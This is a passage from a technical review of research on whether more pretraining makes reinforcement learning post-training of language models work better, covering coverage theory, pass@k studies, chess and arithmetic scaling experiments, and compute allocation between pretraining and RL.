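The complexity terms measure how many meaningfully different models training could have produced. The "fine" term counts small differences between models, and the "coarse" term counts only very large ones. Neither term depends explicitly on response length, because next-token training penalizes a model for giving real text far too low a probability. Each example whose probability is N times too low worsens the model's fit by log N. A model with many such failures would fit the data worse than its competitors, so training would not have produced it.

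This supports the idea that more pre-training data helps reinforcement learning, under several assumptions. The examples must be independent, training must find the best-fitting model of its type, and some model of that type must match the source exactly. The source must also contain good answers at some minimum rate, so the theorem gives no reason to expect more web text to help with a task that nobody has written about. The theorem also doesn't show that larger models have better coverage. Allowing more complex models weakens the bound, and size helps only by making it more plausible that one of them matches the source. The proof is about picking the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues think that GRPO needs some form of coverage too, but describe that connection as less well understood.

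Coverage can also get worse during training, even while a model's average error keeps falling. Chen and colleagues sometimes saw this when they trained models on an artificial graph-reasoning task. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest log-perplexity could therefore get a worse starting point for RL.

### What poor coverage costs

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the number of answers a model must generate from the number someone must check. Its coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the ideal trained model is more likely than the base model to give any particular answer. This is roughly the number of answers a developer must generate with the base model to get a good one.

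They prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm in their framework has to generate about this many answers, unless it checks a large fraction of all possible answers. The required number also has an upper limit that depends on how far training may move the model from the base model. The proof uses a case with a single good answer that the base model rarely gives. An algorithm can either keep sampling until that answer appears or search through an enormous number of possible parameter settings.

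The number of checks, by contrast, can stay small even when coverage is poor, if the algorithm deliberately looks for informative answers. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few checks and whose computation grows only polynomially with the coverage coefficient.

These results hold for a much simplified model, in which the features it computes from text are fixed and training changes only how it weighs them. They also assume that such a model can represent the ideal policy. If the same holds for real models, a stronger base model mainly saves computation. A company with a weaker base model could still reach the same result by generating more answers, but a coverage coefficient 100 times higher could mean generating at least 100 times as many. When checking answers is expensive because it requires laboratory experiments or human experts, a better exploration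 method might save more than a better base model would.

### Does RL add new abilities or sharpen old ones?

The useful-group formula describes one update, but p changes during training. As a model masters some problems, it may become able to solve others that it never could before. The more often this happens, the less a weak base model limits what RL can eventually achieve.

Researchers have tried to determine whether RL adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable by measuring pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If the model's success rate on a problem is p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% success rate therefore has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. If RL raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises to 60% but pass@256 only rises from 92% to nearly 100%, because RL has only made an existing ability more reliable.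 If the success rate was practically zero before RL, both numbers increase substantially. So researchers can give the base model hundreds of attempts and see whether it catches up with the trained one.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the Minerva mathematics problems than its RL-trained version. In a separate run, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell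 steadily.

The base models do not seem to have solved hard problems just by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, those with success rates below 5%. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model solved, at least one solution had correct reasoning. The programming results also suggest that the base models weren't guessing, because it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues also found that RL-trained models wrote solutions that the base models were already likely to produce. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

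If RL only makes a base model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, then the base model's pass@k at large k is a ceiling for pass@1 after RL, and better pretraining raises that ceiling. But a higher ceiling does not guarantee a larger gain from RL. Suppose a weaker base model has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@256 of 60%, while a stronger one has 50% and 80%. The stronger model can reach a higher score after RL, but it can gain at most 30 points, compared with 40 for the weaker one. To predict whether better pretraining leads to larger gains, we would need to know how it changes both pass@1 and pass@k.

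It is also unclear whether the ceiling holds for today's much longer RL runs. All six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the trained models were still far below the supposed ceiling. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually take a model past it.

### Combining old skills into new ones

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that RL was unlikely to teach new skills on problems that base models could already solve. They invented a task that could not have appeared in pretraining, in which the model had to predict the output of functions that transform strings of letters. The 25 functions had meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B what each function does by fine-tuning it on correct solutions. Then they applied RL to problems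 that combined two functions, without showing the definitions again. They drew 16 attempts per problem and discarded groups that were all right or all wrong.

Accuracy on problems with three nested functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on problems with four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never practiced on either. RL on single functions left accuracy on the three-function problems near zero, and imitating correct solutions to the same two-function problems never raised it above 2.6%. With five nested functions, the trained model's lead in pass@k grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. On the easier one- and two-function problems, the lead shrank with more attempts, as in their study.

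The new skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on strings raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35% for a model that had already learned the basics of Countdown, but a model that hadn't learned them failed completely.

This suggests another way a stronger base model could help RL. If RL can combine skills, a base model that knows more of them gives it far more combinations to work with, including some that the base model would never produce by itself. Yuan and colleagues conclude that base models with the necessary basic skills are valuable. But they used the same base model throughout their experiment and taught it the skills through fine-tuning. A developer who can list the missing skills could do the same without repeating pretraining. Pretraining has the advantage when nobody knows in advance which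 skills a task will need.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how easily models learn to combine skills through RL. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills through RL but usually failed on problems that required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of combined problems in training. That explanation does not fit *Select and Improve* (2026), in which the RL problems did combine skills, by chaining three to five calculations. RL helped a great deal if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two calculations. Otherwise it did not help at all, even though the model could do each calculation separately. Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), likewise found that fine-tuning created the ability to combine operations in short programs and that RL only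 maintained it.

The useful-group formula offers a possible explanation. Yuan's model must have solved some two-function problems within 16 attempts, because otherwise the filter would have discarded every group. But the model in *Select and Improve* may have been unable to solve chains of three to five calculations until it had seen some two-part examples.

### A problem that went from 0% to 100%

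*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports both sharpening and discovery, depending on the setup. Its main test uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model had seen a solution written in it. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept tapes that contain a certain pattern. A 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 solved none of these in 128 attempts per puzzle.

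Ordinary GRPO, with a reward only for passing every test, made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. The programs improved for about 100 steps and then stopped improving, and almost none passed every test. When the researchers switched back to the strict reward from that point, the model kept exploring for about 450 steps with a success rate below 1%, and then suddenly learned to solve nearly all of the puzzles.

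The base model may have been able to solve the puzzle even though it failed all 128 attempts. With a success rate of 0.1%, it would fail every attempt 88% of the time. For a developer with a limited budget, however, the difference between zero and very rare hardly matters. The more important finding is that the same base model learned nothing from one version of RL and almost everything from another. A forecaster who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the task needed more pretraining.

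The recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where partial credit never led to a single complete solution. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model then solved 60–70% of several kinds of problem that combined features it had practiced separately, but almost none that called for a qualitatively different approach. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure on the harder puzzles partly to the model's capacity. That would be a clear case of scaling making reinforcement learning more likely to work, but they did not show that a larger or longer-trained model succeeds with the same recipe.

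Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argue that RL mostly sharpens what a model can already do when the reward is all-or-nothing, the problems are narrow and the model has little room to think. In their experiments, rewarding intermediate progress led to solutions for many problems that had remained unsolved after 256 attempts. They also suggest that discovery might depend on how well the base model checks answers. If a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, longer chains of trying, checking and revising are more likely to succeed, so RL reinforces them. On this account, a base model that improved at checking could gain more from RL even if its first attempts were no better.

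### Predicting the result of RL from the base model

If the outcome depends on where the model starts, we should be able to predict it by measuring the starting point. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each step when told which step to do.

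A model that scores high on both the individual steps and complete solutions needs only amplification, so ordinary RL should work. If it can do the steps but almost never completes a solution, it needs help combining them, such as examples, easier problems or intermediate rewards. If it can't do the steps either, it first needs more training on those. Yue's models would then be ones that needed only amplification, and Yuan's would be one that could do the steps but not combine them.

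Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 back to 0. Each problem chains two to four operations. Qu fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters in six different ways each, which produced 18 starting points. Qu then trained each one with the same 150 GRPO updates, repeating the training with three random seeds.

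The table shows the average success rate on a single attempt for the models that had learned both operations:

| Model | Examples of combined operations | Before RL | After RL | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% | 26.6 |
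| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% | 67.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% | 47.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% | 43.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% | 3.0 |

Nine of the 18 starting points had solved at least one of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts before RL, and all nine improved. Of the nine that had solved none, eight stayed at zero. The gains tend to be small for models that start near 0% or 100% and large in between, as the formula predicts.

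The exception is Gemma without any combined examples. Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, a success rate of roughly 0.005%. GRPO still brought the model to almost 50%. The formula treats each problem separately, so it leaves out how much a success on one problem can help with others. When the problems are as similar as these, a few successes may be enough for GRPO to work.

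The test gives less support to the second measurement. Every model that had learned both operations could perform each one almost perfectly, including the two Qwen models that gained nothing from RL. Some models that had never practiced the second operation by itself used it correctly in complete solutions but failed when asked to perform it alone. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage improves predictions based on full-solution support. The tasks are also far simpler than real programming or mathematics, and the starting models differ in fine-tuning, not in the amount of pretraining. So the results show that RL depends on the state of the model it starts from, but not how much of that state has to come from scale.

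### Raising the success rate without a larger model

RL needs a success rate well above zero, but more pretraining is only one way to get it, which weakens the case that scaling makes RL more likely to work. In Qu's experiment, 100 examples raised Qwen3's success rate from zero to 6.4%, which was enough for RL to work.

Developers can also give the model part of the solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a method that gives the model the first steps of a known solution. More steps make the problem easier, so the training program can adjust the number to keep the success rate near one half, where groups of attempts are most useful. GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems within 16 attempts without this help. The method made a substantial fraction of the unsolved training problems learnable.

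Easier problems can serve the same purpose if they resemble the target closely enough. Sun and colleagues tried two sets of intermediate problems, similar in difficulty, for their Manufactoria puzzles. Training on problems that required matching patterns of colors, as the target puzzles did, led to near-complete mastery. When the intermediate problems treated the colors as binary numbers instead, the model failed to make progress on the target. Partial rewards remove the need to find suitable intermediate problems, but they require a check that can recognize partial success. Foster and colleagues give a theoretical reason why such step-by-step methods can help so much. Under additional assumptions, exploring one step at a time makes the computation required depend on coverage of each step instead of the whole solution. In the ten-step task above, the model would have to find ten steps, each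 with a 50% chance, which is much easier than finding a whole sequence with a 0.1% chance.

All of these methods can substitute for pretraining. Suppose that a weaker base model solves a problem 0.1% of the time and a stronger one 5% of the time. With ordinary RL, 1.6% of the weaker model's groups are useful, compared with 56% of the stronger model's. If worked solutions raise both success rates to one half, nearly all of both models' groups are useful, and the stronger model loses this advantage. A researcher could then find a large positive interaction for ordinary RL and none for RL with worked solutions.

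But these substitutes aren't available for every task. Known solutions are plentiful for school mathematics but scarce for open research problems. A programming task with 50 tests allows partial credit, while a proof with one missing idea may earn none. Each substitute also helps only on the tasks a developer has prepared it for, whereas a better base model may raise success rates on thousands of tasks at once. The mechanism therefore predicts that a stronger base model will help most on long or unfamiliar tasks that have no worked solutions, no easier versions and no way to measure partial progress.

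Researchers could test how much of a stronger model's advantage comes from its higher success rate. They would give the weaker model enough of each solution to succeed as often as the stronger one does unaided, apply the same amount of RL to both, and then compare how well they score when neither gets help. If the weaker model caught up, developers could make up for less pretraining with better training problems. If it still gained less, pretraining must also help in some other way, perhaps by letting the model learn more from each success.

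## Experiments that vary pretraining and hold the post-training method fixed

The most direct way to test whether scaling makes post-training improvements more likely to work is to give the same post-training to base models that differ only in their pretraining. This is expensive with large language models, so Shen and colleagues used chess, which small models can learn to play reasonably well and in which a program can check every move.

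### The chess experiment

Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in chess games that people played on Lichess in 2022. Each move is encoded as four tokens: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check. The training runs used between 200 million and 52 billion tokens.

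Supervised fine-tuning then trained the models to reason before moving. For each of 33,000 puzzles, the training text listed several ways the game might continue and gave the best one as the answer. In the RL stage, the models made eight attempts at each puzzle, and GRPO rewarded an attempt only if every move matched the solution.

RL takes a lot of compute even for small models, so Shen and colleagues used four of the sizes at this stage, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. They took several checkpoints of each, for 36 combinations of size and pretraining, and ran RL on each combination for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. The method was the same every time, so any systematic difference in the results should come from pretraining. Their main analysis used puzzles of intermediate difficulty because the stronger models soon came close to their limit on the easiest ones.

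### A higher level and a steeper slope

They summarize the results in one equation:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles that a model solves in one attempt after RL. L is its log-perplexity after pretraining, measured on games it had not seen. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ operations.

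When a model has had exactly the reference amount of RL, the bracket is zero, so f(L) is the model's score at that point. The slope, g, is how much the score rises each time RL compute grows tenfold. If g is 0.05, going from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations adds 5 percentage points.

A better base model could have a higher f and the same g as a weaker one. Additional RL would then add the same number of points to both models, so the better one would keep a constant lead. If g also rises with pretraining, the same additional RL adds more points to the better base model, which is the tailwind in the strict sense.

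The level after RL and the slope both improved with pretraining. Log-perplexity predicted the level at the reference amount, with a rank correlation of −0.99. The slope had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Model size had a weaker effect on the slope, with a coefficient about half as large.

Scaling up pretraining raises the slope modestly. Shen and colleagues refitted the equation four times, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, ten times more pretraining tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times more parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4. So if two models are the same size but one was pretrained on ten times as much chess data, a tenfold increase in RL compute should raise that model's score by a little under 2 points more than the other's.

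The slope describes the return to additional RL. To find the gain from RL as a whole, we also need the scores before it, for which Shen and colleagues fitted a separate curve. The two curves together give the four scores needed for the interaction test, here for two illustrative values of log-perplexity:

| Log-perplexity | Before RL | After the reference amount of RL | Gain in points | Odds of success |
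|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 | × 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 | × 2.8 |

The interaction is clearly positive in percentage points, at about 6 points, but almost disappears in odds. The curve for scores before RL also fits the data only loosely, so the small difference in odds could easily be an error. There is good evidence that RL raises the number of puzzles solved by more when the base model is better, but much weaker evidence that it adds more underlying ability.

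The equation predicts well within the range of the data. When Shen and colleagues left out one run and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. But when they left out every run of the largest model, the error rose to almost 5 points. That is more than the equation would attribute to a tenfold difference in pretraining tokens over a hundredfold increase in RL compute.

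### Why a short run does not reveal the ceiling

A straight line on a logarithmic scale can't describe RL forever, because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study what happens over longer runs. They found that the score follows an S-shaped curve:

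R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the RL compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises.

Early in a run, when C is much smaller than C_mid, a run with a high ceiling that takes more compute to approach looks almost the same as one with a low ceiling that takes less. For example, if two runs both start at 20% and B is 1, a run that gets halfway to a ceiling of 50% after 10,000 GPU-hours looks at first almost the same as a run that gets halfway to a ceiling of 80% after 20,000.

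| GPU-hours of RL | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 47% | 70% |

After 1,000 hours, you couldn't distinguish the two with any realistic benchmark. Early rankings can even reverse later. When Khatri and colleagues let a model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but ended up with a higher score.

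Predictions also depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Khatri and colleagues' longest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, used 100,000 GPU-hours and leveled off at about 65%. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted this almost exactly. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pretraining, predicted 100%.

A long enough run can reveal the ceiling, at least with a stable method. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of such predictions depends on the mix of training problems and the subject being tested.

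Most of the chess runs ended well before the curve leveled off, so Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines. This makes their slopes harder to interpret, because an S-shaped curve is shallow at the bottom, steep in the middle and shallow again near the ceiling. A model with more pretraining could have a steeper slope because its ceiling is higher, because its whole curve is steeper, or because it is closer to the middle of the curve. In the last case, the slope for a model with less pretraining would increase later, and more RL could make up for less pretraining.

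The smallest models provide some evidence that the ceiling does rise. RL on the 20-million-parameter models ran long enough for the curves to start leveling off. The ten estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower log-perplexity. If this is also true of larger models, no amount of RL would fully make up for less pretraining. Shen and colleagues estimate that finding the ceilings of the larger models would take about ten times as much RL compute per run.

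Saturation can also hide a benefit of scale for RL. On the easiest puzzles, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models approached their limit quickly, so their slopes were low even though they played best. A researcher who looked only at those puzzles would have concluded that scale makes RL less effective.

### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

A company with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between pretraining and RL. More pretraining gives RL a better starting point but leaves less compute for it. Shen and colleagues worked out which split solves the largest share of puzzles in one attempt, for a range of compute budgets.

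With small budgets, nearly all of the compute should go to pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. When the equation was also used to choose the model size, the best share for RL was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did. The scores change little near the best split, so the exact percentages matter less than the upward trend.

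Pretraining can still be useful when the best share of compute for RL rises. If a compute budget grew tenfold while that share went from 20% to 28%, compute for RL would grow 14-fold and compute for pretraining ninefold. A company that kept pretraining at its old level and put all the new compute into RL would get a worse result than one that expanded both.

The best split also depends on the number of attempts. With 16 attempts per puzzle, RL helped the 20-million-parameter model at first, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised these scores more than using the same compute for RL. A developer who can generate many answers and check them automatically therefore has more reason to put compute into pretraining than one who needs the first answer to be right.

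### What RL changed on easy and hard puzzles

Chess makes it possible to see why RL helps so much less with 16 attempts, because each position has few enough legal moves to calculate the probability that a model gives to each one. Shen and colleagues did this for a 50-million-parameter model before and after RL, averaging over 128 chains of thought per puzzle.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move that previously had a probability below 5%, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favored, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In one very hard position, the correct move had almost no probability after pretraining and became the model's first choice after RL, although a wrong move also kept a large share of the probability.

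If RL had only sharpened the model's existing preferences, those preferences would have changed by the same simple rule in every position. After 750 steps, that rule explained only about 56% of the variation, so whether RL sharpens existing behavior or discovers new behavior has no single answer, even for one model. Whether scaling makes RL more likely to work depends most on the wrong moves the base model prefers. RL can strengthen the right move if the base model already ranks it highly, but if the base model strongly prefers a wrong move, RL may reinforce that preference.

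RL improved planning less. The models learned to consider more alternatives at each point but did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with solutions that required more than five moves. RL at this scale therefore did little to improve performance on the long tasks where a stronger base model should help most.

### The same pattern in mathematics

Chess differs from language, and the chess experiments were very small. Pretraining GPT-3 took roughly 5,000 times as much compute as pretraining the largest chess model. So Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary language model of 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same fine-tuning on worked solutions and the same RL on about 25,000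 problems.

The results had the same form. On 500 held-out problems, checkpoints with lower log-perplexity reached higher scores after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. This is the closest thing to a clean test of the tailwind in language models, because pretraining grew 20-fold while the architecture, size, fine-tuning and RL stayed the same.

The experiment can't show whether model size matters, because it used only one size. It also can't separate the effect of more pretraining from the effect of more mathematical text, because going from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens gave the model about 20 times as much mathematical text, and the tests were all mathematical.

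### More parameters or more relevant text

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tests that distinction. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. To vary size and data separately, they also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same text, and another with 1 billion parameters on that text plus 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. They applied RL to checkpoints of all three until the scores stopped improving, and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems.

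| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute | Gain from RL on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 3 × 10²⁰ | Baseline |
| 4 billion | 50 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | No larger |
| 1 billion | 60 billion, including 10 billion rich in mathematics | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | Substantially larger |

Quadrupling compute by adding parameters raised scores both before and after RL, but did not increase the gain from RL. Using 20% more compute to train on relevant text increased that gain considerably.

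This experiment largely agrees with the chess results, even though its much better-resourced base model gained no more from RL. Shen and colleagues also found that the number of tokens mattered more than the number of parameters. Every token in their chess corpus was relevant to the test, so more pretraining always meant more relevant pretraining. Neither experiment shows that RL on mathematics would benefit from 10 billion more tokens of ordinary web text.

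However, Shen and colleagues measured how fast scores rose during RL, while Bansal and colleagues measured the total gain after RL had finished. A better base model could learn faster and still have the same total gain, especially if it started with a higher score.

Model size may still matter. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter to make good use of its size. The 1-billion-parameter model had 50, but the 4-billion-parameter model had only 12.5. The larger model may have had the capacity for skills that it saw too little text to learn. The chess results may also exaggerate the importance of data. In chess, ten times more data cuts the error due to limited data almost fivefold, while the usual estimates for language imply a cut of only about half.

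It is also unclear whether the additional mathematics counts as scaling. The added text included nearly a billion tokens of conversational solutions to problems in the style of the test. Developers often add such text during mid-training, and proponents of the methods-only view would call that a method, since developers could still do it during a pause in scaling.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, isolates the effect of pretraining content more sharply than the previous two experiments. The researchers generated arithmetic word problems and controlled their difficulty through the number of calculations. The same calculations could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each. Most problems used one setting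 and ranged from easy to hard. A second setting appeared only in very simple problems, and the researchers varied how often it appeared.

Every model then received the same RL on problems of all difficulties, half of them in the second setting. RL failed to teach the models to solve problems in that setting when it had made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it had made up 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 calculations, and the share of problems solved within 128 attempts rose by as much as 60 percentage points.

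These models all had the same size, number of training tokens and pretraining compute, but the gain from RL ranged from almost nothing to very large because of differences in 1% of the text. This fits the earlier argument that RL can combine skills only if the model already has the basic ones. It also means that pretraining compute alone isn't enough to forecast how well RL will work. Ten times more compute might go into more parameters, more text of the same kind, or text that fills a gap in the data. These experiments suggest that it would help RL least in the first case and most in the last.

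More compute could still fill the gaps in practice, because a larger sample of the web is likely to contain enough examples of rare skills that no developer thought to add. If 1% of a narrow corpus is enough, a much smaller share might be enough in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of examples or their proportion matters, and the answer would greatly affect how much scaling helps.

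Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed compute budget between RL and more next-token training. They started with a model that had seen problems with up to 10 calculations, and used problems with 11 to 14 for both kinds of training. Spending 20% of the budget on RL gave the best single-attempt scores on problems of that length. Spending 80% on RL worked better on problems with 15 to 20 calculations, which the model had not seen in training. On these longer problems, combining the two kinds of training beat RL alone by 10.8 points. As in chess, further next-token training was still useful alongside RL, even with a small budget.

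### Pretraining can make RL more reliable

These comparisons measure how well RL works, but Bansal and colleagues also saw it succeed or fail by chance. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, RL raised the score of a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18%. By the same rule of thumb, a model of that size would need 20 billion tokens.

But this was one of the successful runs. For checkpoints between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens, changing only the random seed (the number that sets the random choices in training) could determine whether RL produced a real improvement. The reward during training looked nearly identical in good and bad runs, so a developer would have had no early warning. The problem was gone by 10 billion tokens.

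This is the most literal support for the claim that pretraining makes post-training more likely to work. It is a reason to compare success rates over many seeds as well as average gains. Published results can understate the effect, as happens here because the main comparison includes the good runs on early checkpoints but leaves out the failures. For today's large models, the effect may no longer matter on simple problems like these, but it could return whenever developers try RL on tasks that their models can barely do.

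### Comparisons across larger models

Other researchers have run RL on models that companies had already released. These studies reach much larger sizes and generally find that size helps.

The widest range comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They applied the same GRPO training on mathematics to seven models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and repeated each run three times. They describe the results with the equation

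log(failure rate) = −k(N) × log(compute) + E(N)

Here k is the learning efficiency. If k is 0.1, ten times more RL compute reduces the failure rate by about 21%. Efficiency rose with model size, but the increase slowed after 32 billion parameters, as in the formula k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N). A model of size N₀ has half the maximum efficiency, K_max, and one twice as large has two thirds. Tan and colleagues found that the same equations fitted Meta's Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

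This is evidence that larger size helps RL work better, with a strong effect among small models and a weak one among large models. But measuring improvement by failure rate favors models with higher starting scores, as in the earlier comparison of measures. Larger Qwen models started with higher scores, so some of the increase in k would appear even if RL improved every model's odds of success equally. Researchers could estimate how much by refitting the same runs using odds instead of failure rate.

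Larger models also have a disadvantage when compute is fixed. The 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because each training step on a smaller model needs less compute, so it could be trained for more steps.

Khatri and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters for each token and has many more in total. Scout had a much higher performance ceiling and overtook the smaller model's result with one sixth of the RL compute. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to use tools under four reward schemes. The 7-billion model learned fastest and most steadily under all four, and it gained more percentage points during training than the smaller models did.

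In Bansal's experiment, four times as many parameters added nothing to the gain from RL. This result disagrees with the Scout comparison partly because it concerns the gain, while the Scout comparison mostly shows a higher final score. Bansal's larger model also had a higher final score. In addition, companies train the models they release on trillions of tokens, so the larger ones have had far more opportunity than Bansal's to make use of their size. Scout also differs from the 8-billion-parameter model in design and training data, so it is impossible to say how much of its advantage comes from scale.

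Models of similar size can respond very differently to the same training. Cheng and colleagues ran RL with the same 48,000 mathematics problems on Qwen3 14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, Qwen's single-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% while Gemma's fell. The starting points were not quite equivalent, since Gemma had already been instruction-tuned, but neither size nor compute would have predicted the difference.

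### One recipe for every model

These experiments are informative because they hold the post-training method fixed, but a single recipe can suit some base models better than others. In the chess experiment, for example, the fine-tuning texts were longer than the pretraining games, and a setting that should have helped the models handle the greater length was missing by mistake. When Shen and colleagues tried the corrected setting, fine-tuning results improved, particularly for the smaller models. The main experiments therefore put small models at a disadvantage, which would make size look more useful than it is.

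The example chains of thought could have had the opposite effect, because a 200-million-parameter model wrote them for every size. The smaller models therefore learned from a stronger model, and the largest learned from a weaker one. Both problems affect comparisons between sizes much more than comparisons between checkpoints of the same size, which is another reason to trust the finding about pretraining tokens more than the estimates for model size.

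Changing the recipe can also move the ceiling for the same base model. In an early version of Khatri and colleagues' method, the programs that generated answers calculated slightly different probabilities from the programs that trained the model on those answers. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. As with the Manufactoria puzzles, results from the early version alone would have made the base model look more limited than it was.

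How much that fix helped also depended on the model. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined it with their other improvements, removing it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but Scout still performed better with it. If they had tuned their recipe only on the smaller model, they might have dropped the fix as unnecessary and then underestimated how much RL could improve the larger one.

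## Checking whether a method needs a minimum model size

Some methods seem to help a base model only once it passes a certain size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) calls a method emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough. A pause in pretraining could delay any future method of this kind. The four best-known examples are from 2021 and 2022.

### Four methods that failed on small models

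Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, meant to teach the model to follow instructions for tasks it has never practiced. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned five sizes of a Google model on about 40 tasks and tested them on kinds of task left out of the tuning, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tuning substantially improved the scores of the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered the scores of those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggest that the 40 tasks may have used up the small models' entire capacity, while the large models had room left to learn how to follow instructions.

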